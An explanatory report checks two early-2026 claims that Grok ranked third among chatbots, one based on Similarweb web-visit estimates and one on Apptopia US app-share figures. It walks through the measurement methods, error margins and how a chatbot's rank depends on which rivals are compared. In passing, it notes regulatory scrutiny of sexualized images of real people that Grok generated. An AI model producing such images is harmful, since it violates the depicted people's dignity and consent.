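# Grok's Rise to Third Place Among AI Chatbots in Early 2026

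## What was reported about Grok in January and February 2026

Grok is a chatbot, a program that answers questions, writes text and code, and makes pictures and short videos on request. It runs on a family of large language models of the same name and competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Elon Musk founded xAI, the company that makes Grok, in March 2023, and it released the first version that November. For most of the next two years Grok was a minor product. In early 2026, two research firms published estimates that ranked it third among chatbots, one by website visits worldwide and the other by use in the United States.

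### Where people use Grok, and who owns it

People can use Grok for free at grok.com, in the Grok phone app, and inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Built In's *Grok* lists four paid plans with higher limits, two of which are subscriptions to X. X users can open Grok from the navigation bar or summon it by tagging its account in a post. This use inside X is called embedded Grok. Counts of visits to grok.com or of people using the Grok app miss anyone who uses Grok only inside X.

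Grok was available only through X until January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Startup xAI Launches App Offering Access to Grok Chatbot*, and for most of that time only to paying subscribers. The iPhone app became available worldwide that January, and an Android version followed in February. Several published growth figures start in January 2025, when the iPhone app was a few weeks old and there was no Android version, so almost any later share would look like a steep rise.

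Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. xAI acquired X's parent company on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. Garfinkle and Oreskovic (2026) compared the sequence to a Russian doll in *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up*. The AI company was still called xAI in January and February 2026. It has since changed its name to SpaceXAI, and on October 4, 2026 Musk announced another change, to SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

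### The two claims

Aigazine's *Grok beats DeepSeek with 314 million visits in January* reported that Grok ranked third worldwide among AI chatbots in web visits in January 2026, behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It cited data from the traffic-research firm Similarweb, which put Grok at 314.0 million visits and DeepSeek at 298.3 million. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's AI traffic lead narrows as Gemini gains share* noted that Grok was already ahead of DeepSeek for the first time in Similarweb's mid-January data.

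Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), published on February 13, reported that Grok's US market share rose to 17.8% in January, according to data from the app-research firm Apptopia. That made it "the third most-used chatbot in the country" after the same two rivals. The story appeared while regulators were looking into sexualized images that Grok had made of real people. It also came eleven days after SpaceX bought xAI, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, and a few months before SpaceX offered its shares to the public.

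Alex Kantrowitz, an independent journalist who writes the newsletter Big Technology, published Apptopia's data on February 3, before Reuters did. He specified in *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that Apptopia had measured each chatbot's share "among daily U.S. users of its mobile app." Reuters wrote only of "market share," which a reader could easily take to cover websites, embedded Grok, or revenue. Kantrowitz gave Grok's January share as 15.2%, while Reuters gave it as 17.8%.

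The two claims cover the same month and give Grok the same rank, but Similarweb's is about websites worldwide and Apptopia's is about phone apps in the United States. Someone in Lagos who types a question at grok.com, for example, adds to Similarweb's total but not to Apptopia's. Either claim could be right while the other is wrong, so neither confirms the other.

### What the measures mean

A visit is one session on a website. In Similarweb's *Total Visits*, a visit starts when somebody opens a page and includes every further page they open until they have been inactive for more than 30 minutes. Activity after such a gap, or after midnight, counts as a new visit. For example, asking Grok about the weather at 8:00, a train at 8:20 and dinner at 18:00 counts as two visits, as does chatting without a break from 23:50 to 0:10.

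Similarweb combines visits from computers and phone browsers. Its AI chatbot tracker measures visits by web domain and leaves out embedded assistants, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data* pointed out. The omission matters for Grok because embedded access made up roughly a fifth of its visits in a broader January count, also from Similarweb data, according to Aigazine's *Grok traffic surges to 385.7M visits as direct usage expands*.

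A unique visitor is a person or device counted once a month, however often it returns. In practice, the count is closer to the number of devices than the number of people. Similarweb's *Unique Visitors* explains that the firm sees one identifier per device and adds the desktop and mobile totals without removing the overlap, so a person who uses Grok on a laptop and a phone is counted twice.

App use is usually measured in daily active users (DAU), which *DAU*, an entry in Unity's glossary for app developers, defines as the number of people who open an app on a given day. A DAU figure for a month is normally a daily average. Monthly active users (MAU) are the people who use a product at least once in the month. In a 30-day month, a person who opens the app every day adds one to the average DAU and a person who opens it once adds one-thirtieth, but each adds one to the MAU. An app that many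 people try and few keep will therefore look much better by MAU than by DAU.

Both measures depend on what counts as "use", which firms define differently. SpaceX's MAU figure covers registered users who interacted with Grok or X, in a browser or an app, at least once in 30 days, so it includes people who only read posts on X. SpaceX separately reports how many people used Grok's AI features, and at the end of March 2026 they were about a fifth of the total. The threshold for counting a user also affects the results. Apptopia's February brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), put the proportion of AI users with at least two chatbot apps at about 20%. The firm's July brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (Apptopia, 2026), counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month, and put the proportion at 14%.

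A share is one product's figure as a percentage of a total. Web-visit share divides a chatbot's visits by the visits to all the chatbots under comparison. Daily-user share, which is what Apptopia's "market share" amounts to, does the same with DAU:

$$\text{daily-user share of app } i = \frac{\text{DAU}_i}{\text{DAU}_1 + \text{DAU}_2 + \dots + \text{DAU}_n} \times 100\%$$

Whoever publishes the share chooses the comparison set, apps 1 to *n*. The denominator is the sum of each app's users, which is larger than the number of people because someone who opens both ChatGPT and Grok on the same day is counted twice.

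Adding an app to a market-share chart lowers the other apps' shares even if nobody's behavior changes. Apptopia added Meta AI to its US chart in July 2026, saying that it had become the fourth-biggest chatbot and that "continuing to exclude it just felt mean." Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the January brief, put ChatGPT's share of American daily users at about 35%, and the February brief put it at 45.3%. Apptopia described ChatGPT as losing share, so a real gain of ten points in a month is hard to believe. A change in the list of apps seems the likelier explanation.

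All of these figures are estimates that Similarweb and Apptopia project from a sample of devices and other data, rather than counts from the server records of xAI or OpenAI. Jansen, Jung and Salminen compared Similarweb's figures for 86 websites, averaged over a year, with those of Google Analytics, a tool that website owners install to count their own traffic. Similarweb's averages were 19.4% lower for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors. If every site's figure were too low by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking could be wrong if the error differs from one site to the next, and an average over 86 sites doesn't show whether it does for two particular chatbots.

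### An invented example

Suppose the market has three chatbots, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each with a website and an app, and the month has 30 days. Every number is made up.

| | Unique visitors to the website | Web visits | App MAU | App DAU (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 million | 30 million | 2 million | 1.0 million |
| Birch | 4 million | 40 million | 3 million | 0.6 million |
| Cedar | 2 million | 10 million | 6 million | 2.0 million |

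Alder's website has the most visitors, but each comes only three times a month. Birch's has fewer than half as many visitors but the most visits, because each visitor comes ten times a month. Among phone apps, Cedar leads in both monthly and daily active users. Birch is second in monthly active users, but Alder has more daily active users than Birch because its users open the app on fifteen days of the month, compared with six for Birch's.

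The four measures produce four different rankings, and each of the three chatbots comes third in at least one of them. Each company could truthfully announce that it is ahead of a rival. The table does not count people who use a chatbot embedded in a social network, so its numbers would stay the same even if Cedar had an embedded version with millions of users.

The three apps have 3.6 million daily users between them. Birch has 0.6 million of these, a 16.7% share that puts it in third place. If the analyst adds a fourth app, Dogwood, with 0.9 million daily users, the total rises to 4.5 million and Birch drops to fourth place with 13.3%, although it has lost no users. Dogwood may have existed all along, but the analyst had not included it in the list.

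### Questions to put to a claim of this kind

1. What did the firm count, and is the lead large enough to survive the error in a panel estimate? Grok's lead over DeepSeek in January was about 5%.
2. Which rivals are in the comparison set? Two reports of Apptopia's data gave Grok 15.2% and 17.8% for the same month, and a reader needs to know what each percentage is a percentage of.
3. Do other counts agree? Unique visitors, surveys and the company's own user numbers each cover people whom web visits and app DAU miss.
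4. What else was happening to the product at the time? For Grok the answer includes the images, the public anger about them and the response of regulators.
5. What caused the growth? An analyst at Emarketer told Reuters that he suspected cross-promotion with X above all, whereas Kantrowitz (2026), in a second article, pointed out that downloads surged just as news of the undressed images broke. Those explanations lead to quite different expectations about the months that followed.
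6. Did the rank last? One month's figures cannot separate a new habit from a burst of curiosity.
7. What were the added users worth to the company? Somebody who opens a free app to make pictures counts as one daily user, exactly like a subscriber, and costs money to serve.

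## Checking the claim about web visits

The claim that Grok was the third most-visited chatbot in January 2026 rests on Similarweb's estimates of 314.0 million visits to grok.com and 298.3 million to deepseek.com. Most readers saw these figures in secondary sources, but Similarweb has published enough of its own data to show that those sources copied them correctly. It is harder to tell whether the estimates are accurate enough to rank the two sites.

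### The January figures

Peter Smith reported on Aigazine that Grok's visits rose 15.81% from December to January. On the same website, Eseandre Mordi listed the changes for five other chatbots, including a 9.29% fall for DeepSeek. Similarweb itself published monthly totals for 2025, and applying these changes to its December totals gives the January totals in this table.

| | Visits, December 2025 | Change | Visits, January 2026 | Web-visit share, January |
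|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5,518.0 million | +3.73% | 5,723.8 million | 64.5% |
| Gemini | 1,735.3 million | +19.21% | 2,068.7 million | 23.3% |
| Grok | 271.2 million | +15.81% | 314.0 million | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek | 328.9 million | −9.29% | 298.3 million | 3.4% |
| Claude | 172.7 million | +17.51% | 202.9 million | 2.3% |
| Perplexity | 179.6 million | −5.31% | 170.0 million | 1.9% |

The results for Grok and DeepSeek match the totals Mordi reported. The Gemini result agrees with Fortune (2026), which wrote that preliminary data showed Gemini passing 2 billion monthly visits for the first time.

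The shares come from *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a compilation of Similarweb data by the marketing agency Momentic. It also includes a seventh chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, with 1.1%. The shares are also consistent with the visit counts. Including about 100 million visits to Copilot, the seven sites had roughly 8.9 billion visits, of which Grok had 3.54% and DeepSeek 3.36%. Grok therefore led fourth-place DeepSeek by less than 0.2 percentage points, while second-place Gemini had more than six times as many visits as Grok.

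Similarweb updates its tracker during the month, so the editions show roughly when Grok passed DeepSeek. In the early January edition that Search Engine Journal covered, DeepSeek was still ahead, with 3.7% to Grok's 3.4%. By January 16, Grok had 3.5% and DeepSeek 3.3%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Grok had about 9 to 11 million visits a day throughout January. DeepSeek's daily visits fell sharply at times and recovered, matching Grok's on its best days. Over the whole month, Grok averaged about half a million more visits a day than DeepSeek.

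Grok's visits grew at about the same rate in January as in the previous three months. They had jumped to 202.7 million in March 2025, after xAI released the Grok 3 model, and then stayed between 158 and 204 million until October. They rose by 15.6% in October, 14.7% in November, 15.7% in December and 15.8% in January. Smith wrote that the climb "accelerated noticeably" at the end. That is true of the number of visits added, but the growth rate barely rose.

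Growth figures for the whole of 2025 are much less useful. Similarweb's 22,388% figure for Grok is measured from January 2025, when grok.com had only 1.2 million visits.

### How Similarweb estimates visits

On its method page Similarweb lists four kinds of data that go into its estimates:

- **Devices.** Similarweb runs a set of consumer products that record, anonymously, which websites and apps people's devices open. Jansen and his co-authors, whose test of Similarweb's accuracy comes up below, wrote that this panel reportedly had 400 million users when they did their work.
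- **Websites that share their own counts.** Some owners let Similarweb read their Google Analytics account or a similar tool.
- **Partners.** Internet providers, measurement companies and advertising platforms supply further data on traffic.
- **Public information.** Similarweb collects data from public web pages and adds statistics such as the population of each country.

The company then cleans these data, removes what it takes to be automated traffic, and combines them. The next step, calibration, matters most for accuracy. Similarweb compares the counts that some websites share with its other data for those sites, and uses the comparison to correct its estimates for websites that share nothing.

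In a simplified example with invented numbers, a news site shares its own count of 50 million visits in a month. Devices in the panel made 100,000 of them, so each panel visit stands for 500 visits in total. A chatbot's website shares no count, but the same devices visited it 600,000 times. Multiplying by 500 gives an estimate of 300 million visits. The estimate is right only if the chatbot's users are as likely as the news site's readers to have a device in the panel. If they are more likely to have one, so that each panel visit stands for only 450 visits, the true figure is 270 million.

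Similarweb's real models are much more elaborate, and the company keeps the details secret, but they still depend on the websites that share their counts. Similarweb's *Expanding Our Direct Measurement* reports that more than 100,000 sites and apps share data directly with the company. Similarweb had just added more of them, and it warned customers that they might see more desktop visits to websites in the United Kingdom and Japan as a result. Those numbers could go up even if people there browsed no more than before.

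grok.com was not among the sites with a confirmed count. On its January 2026 page for the site, Similarweb (2026) displayed the label "Showing Similarweb estimated data" and invited the owner to verify the numbers by connecting Google Analytics. DeepSeek's count is probably an estimate as well. The only analytics tool listed for it in Similarweb's *DeepSeek Market Share Analysis for January 2026* (2026) is one made by the Chinese search company Baidu, which suggests, but does not prove, that there was no Google Analytics account to connect.

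Similarweb's published totals, such as 271,154,744 visits to Grok in December, look more exact than they are. In its answers to customers' questions, Similarweb explains that downloaded data even contain fractions of a visit because the numbers come from a model. The last six digits of Grok's total also come from that model and carry no information about how many people visited.

### How accurate the estimates are

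*Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) is the best independent test. It compares Similarweb's estimates with site owners' Google Analytics counts, using monthly averages from September 2019 to August 2020. The researchers worked down a public list of popular websites and kept the 91 for which Similarweb could display both numbers. They then dropped five where the two differed by orders of magnitude, leaving 86.

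Similarweb underestimated visits at 66 of the 86 sites, overestimated them at 15, and came within about 5% at the other five. The paper gives the average shortfall as 19.4%, but in its totals, Similarweb's estimate of 1,060 million visits is 38% below Google's count of 1,704 million.

Similarweb did much better at ranking the sites. The correlation between the two sets of figures was 0.954, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the sites ranged from about 2,000 to 292 million visits a month, and a method can easily tell a site with a million visits from one with a hundred million. The correlation over such a range can be high even if many closely ranked sites are in the wrong order, and Grok and DeepSeek were closely ranked.

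The test may have been fairly easy. All 86 owners had given Similarweb access to their Google Analytics accounts, and Similarweb uses such data to calibrate its models. If it had used these sites' counts, its estimates for them should be better than its estimates for a site like grok.com. The test also left out the five worst cases. But the data are more than five years older than the January 2026 figures, and Similarweb has changed its models since. Google Analytics is also an imperfect standard, since it misses visitors whose browsers block it and can count bots.

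Jansen and colleagues describe an earlier test in the Czech Republic that compared Similarweb with NetMonitor, a local measurement service. Similarweb's figure was within 30% of NetMonitor's for 49% of 487 websites. Similarweb tended to be too high in that test but too low in Jansen and colleagues' own study, so readers can't apply a standard correction to its numbers.

On a page about its accuracy, Similarweb says it expects its estimates to show the same trends as a site owner's own count, but not to match it exactly. Elsewhere, it says that even two tools installed on the same website can differ by up to 30%. It also says that its estimates improve with the size of the site, which would make them more accurate for both chatbots. But the outside study it cites in support, by the research firm SparkToro, found Similarweb strongest for sites with 5,000 to 100,000 users a month, and both chatbots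 have far more.

### Whether a lead of 5% is enough

Grok had 314.0 million visits to DeepSeek's 298.3 million, a lead of 15.7 million, or 5.3% of DeepSeek's total. An error common to both sites would not change their order, but the order could be wrong if Similarweb counted a larger share of one site's visits than of the other's.

Let *c* be the estimate for a site divided by its true number of visits. Grok was really ahead if

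$$\frac{314.0}{c_{\text{Grok}}} > \frac{298.3}{c_{\text{DeepSeek}}}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{c_{\text{Grok}}}{c_{\text{DeepSeek}}} < 1.053$$

If Similarweb counted 80% of Grok's visits and 76% of DeepSeek's, the two sites were level at 392.5 million visits each. DeepSeek was ahead if Similarweb counted 75% of its visits instead of 76%.

Differences of this size were common in the test by Jansen and colleagues. Their 86 sites form 3,655 pairs. In 990 of these, or 27%, Similarweb's figure was more than 5% too low for one site and more than 5% too high for the other. The share of pairs with a difference that large must be higher, because Similarweb's figures for two sites can both be too low by quite different amounts.

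Two chatbots may well be more alike than two websites picked from that sample, which was 42% news and media, but Grok and DeepSeek have very different audiences. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that 33.5% of DeepSeek's web traffic came from China, 7.1% from Russia and 6.6% from the United States. Grok's largest market is the United States. Of the 86 sites in the accuracy test, 43 belonged to American organizations and only one to a Chinese organization, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well Similarweb measures a site that gets a third of its traffic from China. Similarweb could overestimate or underestimate such a site's traffic.

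Momentic, which publishes these figures every month, advises readers to treat Grok's visit counts as "directional" because grok.com combines chat with other activities and is closely tied to X. It also warns that such estimates can include automated traffic, which often targets AI websites.

An estimate with these error margins cannot settle which of the two sites had more visits in January. It can say a good deal about the direction in which they were moving. If Similarweb catches too few of a site's visits in one month, it probably does so in the next month as well, and the error largely drops out when one compares the same site over time. The trend was strong:

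| | Grok | DeepSeek | Grok as a percentage of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 176.7 million | 333.0 million | 53% |
| October | 204.3 million | 355.3 million | 58% |
| November | 234.4 million | 345.7 million | 68% |
| December | 271.2 million | 328.9 million | 82% |
| January 2026 | 314.0 million | 298.3 million | 105% |

If Similarweb undercounts DeepSeek's traffic by a tenth relative to Grok's, DeepSeek was still slightly ahead in January. If it undercounts Grok's traffic by a fifth relative to DeepSeek's, Grok had already passed DeepSeek in December. In both cases, Grok's traffic roughly doubled relative to DeepSeek's within four months. The data support well the claim that Grok caught up with DeepSeek around the turn of the year, but they aren't precise enough to establish that Grok passed it in January.

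Similarweb's January figures changed slightly. At the start of February, Similarweb editor David Carr gave Kantrowitz a preliminary estimate that Gemini was up another 17%. The later figure was 19.21%, which makes Gemini's January total about 2% higher. An upward revision of that size to DeepSeek's total alone would have cut Grok's lead by more than a third, but Grok would still have been ahead.

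### How much of the change was DeepSeek's decline

In December, Grok had 57.7 million fewer visits than DeepSeek. In January, Grok gained 42.9 million visits and DeepSeek lost 30.6 million. If DeepSeek had stayed at its December level of 328.9 million, Grok would have finished January almost 15 million visits behind and remained in fourth place. To pass DeepSeek in that case, Grok would have had to grow by more than 21%.

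Grok would not have passed DeepSeek without growing, and its growth did more to close the gap than DeepSeek's decline. But a headline that Grok "beat" DeepSeek leaves out that DeepSeek had been shrinking for most of a year. DeepSeek reached 614.7 million visits in February 2025, during the worldwide excitement about its R1 model. By October it had fallen to 355.3 million, which was still more than Grok had in January 2026, and by January it had lost more than half of its February visits.

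Rank is therefore a poor measure of growth. Grok's visits rose about as fast in December as in January, but its rank did not change in December because DeepSeek was still ahead. Claude's visits rose faster than Grok's in January, but Claude only moved from sixth to fifth, passing Perplexity.

### Which uses of Grok the count covers

The 314.0 million visits to grok.com include visits to make pictures or videos as well as visits to chat. The count excludes use of the Grok app, embedded Grok, and software that companies connect to xAI's models.

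Mordi reported a broader total of 385.7 million for January, also from Similarweb data, that includes web visits to embedded Grok. The two totals differ by 71.7 million. Embedded visits had stayed between about 60 and 75 million a month since October, while direct visits rose from about 200 million to more than 310 million, so nearly all of the growth in web visits was on Grok's own website. Neither total would include growth inside X's phone app.

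On the broader tally, Grok led DeepSeek by 87.4 million visits, or 29%, a much safer margin. Grok would also have moved into third place a month earlier, because adding even 60 million embedded visits to December's 271.2 million gives slightly more than DeepSeek's 328.9 million. But the comparison is no longer fair, because other companies offer DeepSeek's models inside their own products and the tally doesn't count that use.

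Similarweb also counts all visits to deepseek.com, which has DeepSeek's company pages and developer service as well as its chatbot. xAI's company pages are at x.ai, which Similarweb counts separately from Grok's site. Counting only chatbot visits would lower DeepSeek's total, but nobody has published by how much.

### Which chatbots are on the list

A chatbot's rank depends on which rivals are counted. Momentic includes general-purpose assistants that have their own web address and more than roughly 50 million visits a month. It leaves out assistants built into other products, such as Meta AI in Facebook and WhatsApp; companion apps such as Character.AI; services such as Poe, which give access to several companies' models; and the big Chinese-language assistants, including Doubao, Ernie and Qwen. Momentic advises reading the lower positions as shares of its seven assistants rather than of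 all chatbot use.

Any omitted website with more than 314 million visits in January would have pushed Grok into fourth place. Meta AI's own site had only 21.6 million in December, since people use Meta AI almost entirely inside Meta's apps. Doubao, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance, is a more serious candidate. Momentic notes that it is larger in China than DeepSeek, but only a third of DeepSeek's January visits, about 100 million, came from China. Doubao's website would have needed more than three times that number to overtake Grok, and Momentic gives no total for it. The figures therefore show only that Grok was third among the seven chatbots in the comparison, not third worldwide.

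Smith went further and called Grok the third most-visited generative AI website in the world. That category has no agreed definition. Moore's ranking, for example, includes established products in which AI has become a central feature. According to The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market*, the ranking uses Similarweb data for the same month, and its top four websites are ChatGPT, Gemini, the design tool Canva and DeepSeek.

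Canva's presence explains why a chatbot might drop a place on that list, but not why DeepSeek is above Grok. That is probably because Moore ranked websites by "unique monthly visits", which appears to mean unique visitors. The firm that ranked Grok third among chatbot websites by visits in January 2026 ranked DeepSeek third by unique visitors that month, because fewer people went to grok.com but they went more often.

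## Checking the claim about US market share

Reuters reported that Grok had 17.8% of the US market in January 2026, but Apptopia, which supplied the data, gave Grok 15.2% for the same month. The arithmetic suggests that both figures come from the same estimates of daily app users. Grok had 15.2% of the daily users of seven chatbot apps, or 17.8% counting only ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Grok ranked third among the seven by a much wider margin than on the web.

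### The two published versions

The 15.2% figure first appeared on February 3, in Kantrowitz's newsletter and in one of the monthly briefs on chatbot apps by Adam Blacker, Apptopia's public relations director. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) repeated it in Fortune two days later.

When Reuters published 17.8% on February 13, it credited Kantrowitz's newsletter with reporting the data first, although the newsletter had printed different numbers. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a second article published that day, again put Grok's share at 15.2%. Everyone who printed that figure got it from Apptopia, so the repetition doesn't make it more reliable.

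The versions also differ on Grok's rivals. ChatGPT has a majority of the market in the Reuters version (52.9%) but not in Apptopia's (45.3%).

### How the two versions fit together

The Reuters market shares for January 2026 are 52.9% for ChatGPT, 29.4% for Gemini and 17.8% for Grok. They add up to 100.1%, with the extra 0.1 percentage points due to rounding, which leaves nothing for Claude, Microsoft Copilot or any other app. Apptopia's shares for the same three apps add up to 85.7%, which leaves 14.3% for the rest.

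If the Reuters version simply leaves out the smaller apps, dividing each of Apptopia's shares by the total for the big three should reproduce it. For Grok in January 2026:

$$\frac{15.2}{45.3 + 25.2 + 15.2} = \frac{15.2}{85.7} \approx 17.7\%$$

In January 2025 the three apps had 85.4% between them. The table gives the results for both months.

| | Published on February 3 | Recalculated for three apps | Published on February 13 |
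|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, January 2026 | 45.3% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemini, January 2026 | 25.2% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Grok, January 2026 | 15.2% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| ChatGPT, January 2025 | 69.1% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini, January 2025 | 14.7% | 17.2% | 17.3% |
| Grok, January 2025 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Four of the six results match exactly, and the other two are 0.1 points too low. Rounding in the published shares can explain both differences. For example, Kantrowitz gave Gemini 25.1% in January 2026, while Apptopia gave it 25.2%. His figure makes the total 85.6% and raises Grok's result from 17.74% to 17.76%, which rounds to 17.8%.

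The December figures fit as well. Apptopia put Grok's share at 12.0% and Reuters put it at 14%, which would be consistent if the three apps had a combined share of about 86%, as they did in both Januaries.

This is an inference from the numbers. Reuters did not list the apps in its comparison, and Blacker never mentions a three-app version in the text of his briefs. Apptopia may have sent Reuters a separate calculation, or Reuters may have dropped the smaller apps itself. A revision of the underlying estimates is much less likely, since it would have had to raise all three shares by about 17% for two separate months, a year apart. Blacker also still gave ChatGPT 45.3% for January in his May brief.

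Both versions are correct for the apps they compare, but 17.8% is a poor figure for Grok's share of the US market because it leaves out apps with about one in seven of the daily users Apptopia counted. The choice of version hardly affects Grok's growth over the year, which is 9.5-fold in one and 9.4-fold in the other, because the big three's combined share was almost the same at the start and end of the year.

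### Which apps and users the share covers

Blacker described the comparison set in March as the "top seven AI chatbot apps" and in April discussed seven by name: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek. Copilot here means Microsoft's consumer app, not Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version.

Apptopia probably used the same seven chatbots in January, because their shares add up to about 100%. Copilot had close to 10% and Claude had 1.5%. That leaves 2.8% for Perplexity and DeepSeek together, which had roughly 2% and 1% in the following months.

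The total also confirms that Apptopia divides by the sum of the apps' daily users. If it divided by the number of people, the shares would add up to more than 100%, because some people use several apps. Apptopia estimated in July that 86% of users regularly used one chatbot app, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. Counting the last group as three, 100 people make 117 app users:

$$86 \times 1 + 11 \times 2 + 3 \times 3 = 117$$

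The Reuters figure of 17.8% is probably not a percentage of people, although Grok's 15.2% of app users would equal 17.8% of people if everybody used all their apps every day. Many people who use two apps in a month don't open both on the same day, so the true adjustment should be smaller. It should also have been smaller in January 2025, because the share of people using several apps was growing. Kantrowitz reported that 20% of chatbot users had at least two apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. Yet the two published versions differ by the same 17% in both Januaries.

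Double counting affects the apps unequally. In January, 58.3% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, but only 1.4% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude, according to Blacker. Most of a small app's users can therefore count toward ChatGPT's share as well as its own.

Meta AI is the most important omission from the seven-app figures. To push Grok into fourth place in January, it would have needed more than 15.2 daily users for every 100 across the seven apps, or more than 13.2% of the total with Meta AI included. It had passed that level by June, when Apptopia put its share at 15%. But in July Apptopia called it the fourth-biggest chatbot "at this point," which suggests that it had climbed recently. Grok was probably ahead of Meta AI in January, though the seven-app figures aren't enough to confirm it.

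The data are also too narrow to show that Grok was third in the country overall. They leave out websites, embedded Grok and, as Nolan noted, the software connections through which businesses prefer to use AI models. They also miss much of Gemini's use, because Google builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine. Apptopia itself cautioned in September that people can reach Gemini in several ways outside its phone app, so a ranking of apps is not a ranking of products. Worldwide, Grok had only about 6% of daily app users in February, less than half its US share.

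### How Apptopia estimates daily users

Apple and Google do not publish how many people open an app each day, so Apptopia has to estimate it. According to an Apptopia help page, the owners of more than 225,000 apps share their download, revenue and advertising figures with the company. Apptopia also scans the two app stores every hour for public data such as each app's rank, price and ratings. It uses the apps that share their figures to model how the public data relate to the real figures, then applies that model to estimate figures for the other apps.

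Apptopia's estimates depend especially on an app's position in the store charts. On its method page, the company says that rank reflects how fast an app gains new users and how much its existing users use it. Apptopia says it gets download, revenue and usage figures by "reverse engineering" the stores' ranking formulas. It also uses signals from reviews, ratings and release notes, and treats the details as trade secrets.

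A simplified example with invented numbers shows the principle. Three apps share their data. The app at rank 5 has 4 million daily users, the app at rank 20 has 1 million, and the app at rank 80 has 250,000. All three fit the rule

$$\text{daily users} = \frac{20 \text{ million}}{\text{rank}}$$

so an app at rank 10 that shares nothing gets an estimate of 2 million.

The rule can overestimate daily users when an app suddenly becomes popular. Suppose a million people download a chatbot out of curiosity, but hardly any of them use it more than once. The downloads move it from rank 10 to rank 5, so the rule doubles its estimated daily users to 4 million. Grok's downloads roughly doubled at the start of January, so this kind of error could have inflated the January share that Reuters reported.

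Apptopia's real models may well correct for such bursts. The company also has a panel of American consumers' devices, which it cites for the time people spend in each app. A panel can show directly whether new users come back, but Apptopia does not explain how much weight it gives the panel when estimating daily users.

### How accurate the estimates are

Apptopia tests its models every month by holding back some of the real figures that app owners share and comparing them with the models' estimates. However, the test it describes covers downloads and revenue, not daily users, and an app can have many downloads but few daily users.

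Apptopia claims that its estimates of absolute values are accurate to within 20%, and that its estimates of trends, growth rates and market share are more accurate. It gives no margin of error for market share and does not say how often its absolute estimates are off by more than 20%.

Apptopia gives more impressive numbers on another page, citing tests by Maiden Century, a firm that evaluates data for investors. The average error was 1.4% across 100 internet companies, with 0.75% for Reddit's daily users in the United States and 2.65% for daily users of the game platform Roblox. But these companies publish their user numbers in quarterly reports. Apptopia presents its data as an input for forecasting those numbers, and forecasters can use past reports to correct estimates that are consistently too high or too low. To do the same for Grok, they would need a comparable series from xAI. None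 of the 20 examples Apptopia lists is a chatbot.

Apptopia's market shares could well be more accurate than its absolute numbers, because an error that affects all seven apps by the same proportion cancels out. Grok's share is wrong only if Apptopia's error for Grok differs from its error for the other six apps.

Let *s* be Grok's estimated share and *t* its true share. Let *r* measure the relative error, so that *r* = 1.2 means that the estimate of Grok's users is 20% too high compared with the estimates for the others. Then

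$$t = \frac{s}{s + r(1 - s)}$$

With *s* = 15.2%, the true share is 13.0% if *r* = 1.2 and 18.3% if *r* = 0.8. An error of 20% for Grok alone thus moves its share by two or three points, about as much as the difference between the two published versions, so the decimal place in either version means very little.

Grok's rank is much safer than its exact share. Copilot, the next app in the set, had about 10%, so Grok had roughly half as many daily users again. Suppose Apptopia's estimate is 20% too high for Grok and 20% too low for Copilot. On the scale of the published shares, the true figures are then

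$$\frac{15.2}{1.2} \approx 12.7 \quad \text{for Grok and} \quad \frac{10}{0.8} = 12.5 \quad \text{for Copilot,}$$

which still leaves Grok just ahead. The same errors in the other direction would not lift Grok above Gemini. On the web, by contrast, a relative error of little more than 5% was enough to put DeepSeek ahead of Grok. If Apptopia's own margin is anywhere near right, Grok really was third among these seven apps.

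### Whether the monthly figures are consistent

In the January brief, Blacker put ChatGPT at about 35% of American daily users in December. That is hard to reconcile with the February brief's figure of 45.3% for January, because it would mean a gain of about ten points in a month.

The later briefs rule out a December figure of 35% in the same series. Blacker wrote in April that ChatGPT's share had just fallen for the fourth month in a row, so it fell every month from December to March, and its December share must have been higher than January's 45.3%. It had been 57% in August 2025 and almost 52% in September.

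If the January brief used a longer list of apps, that list must have been a good deal longer. To lower even 45.3% to 35%, the extra apps would need about 29% as many daily users as the seven apps combined, which is more than Gemini had. If Meta AI were the only addition, it would have needed about 23% of the enlarged total, but it had only 15% as late as June. Apptopia's worldwide figures sometimes include Microsoft 365 Copilot and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, so the January list may have included several other apps.

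Apptopia may instead have revised its estimates, but with the same seven apps, ChatGPT's estimated users would have had to rise by more than 50% relative to the other apps', far outside the 20% margin the company claims. The text may also contain a mistake. Apptopia last edited the January and February pages on March 10, within five minutes of each other, and both figures remain there without an explanation. A longer list of apps is still the most likely reason, but the January brief can't safely be compared with any of the later ones.

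The figures are more consistent from February onward. Blacker wrote that DeepSeek's 114,000 daily users in March were about 1% of the total, and Apptopia gave Copilot 1.1 million daily users when its share was near 10%. Both imply a total of around 11 million. Blacker described Perplexity's share as below 2% in February and then as "down to 2.1%" in March, but discrepancies like this are too small to affect Grok's January rank.

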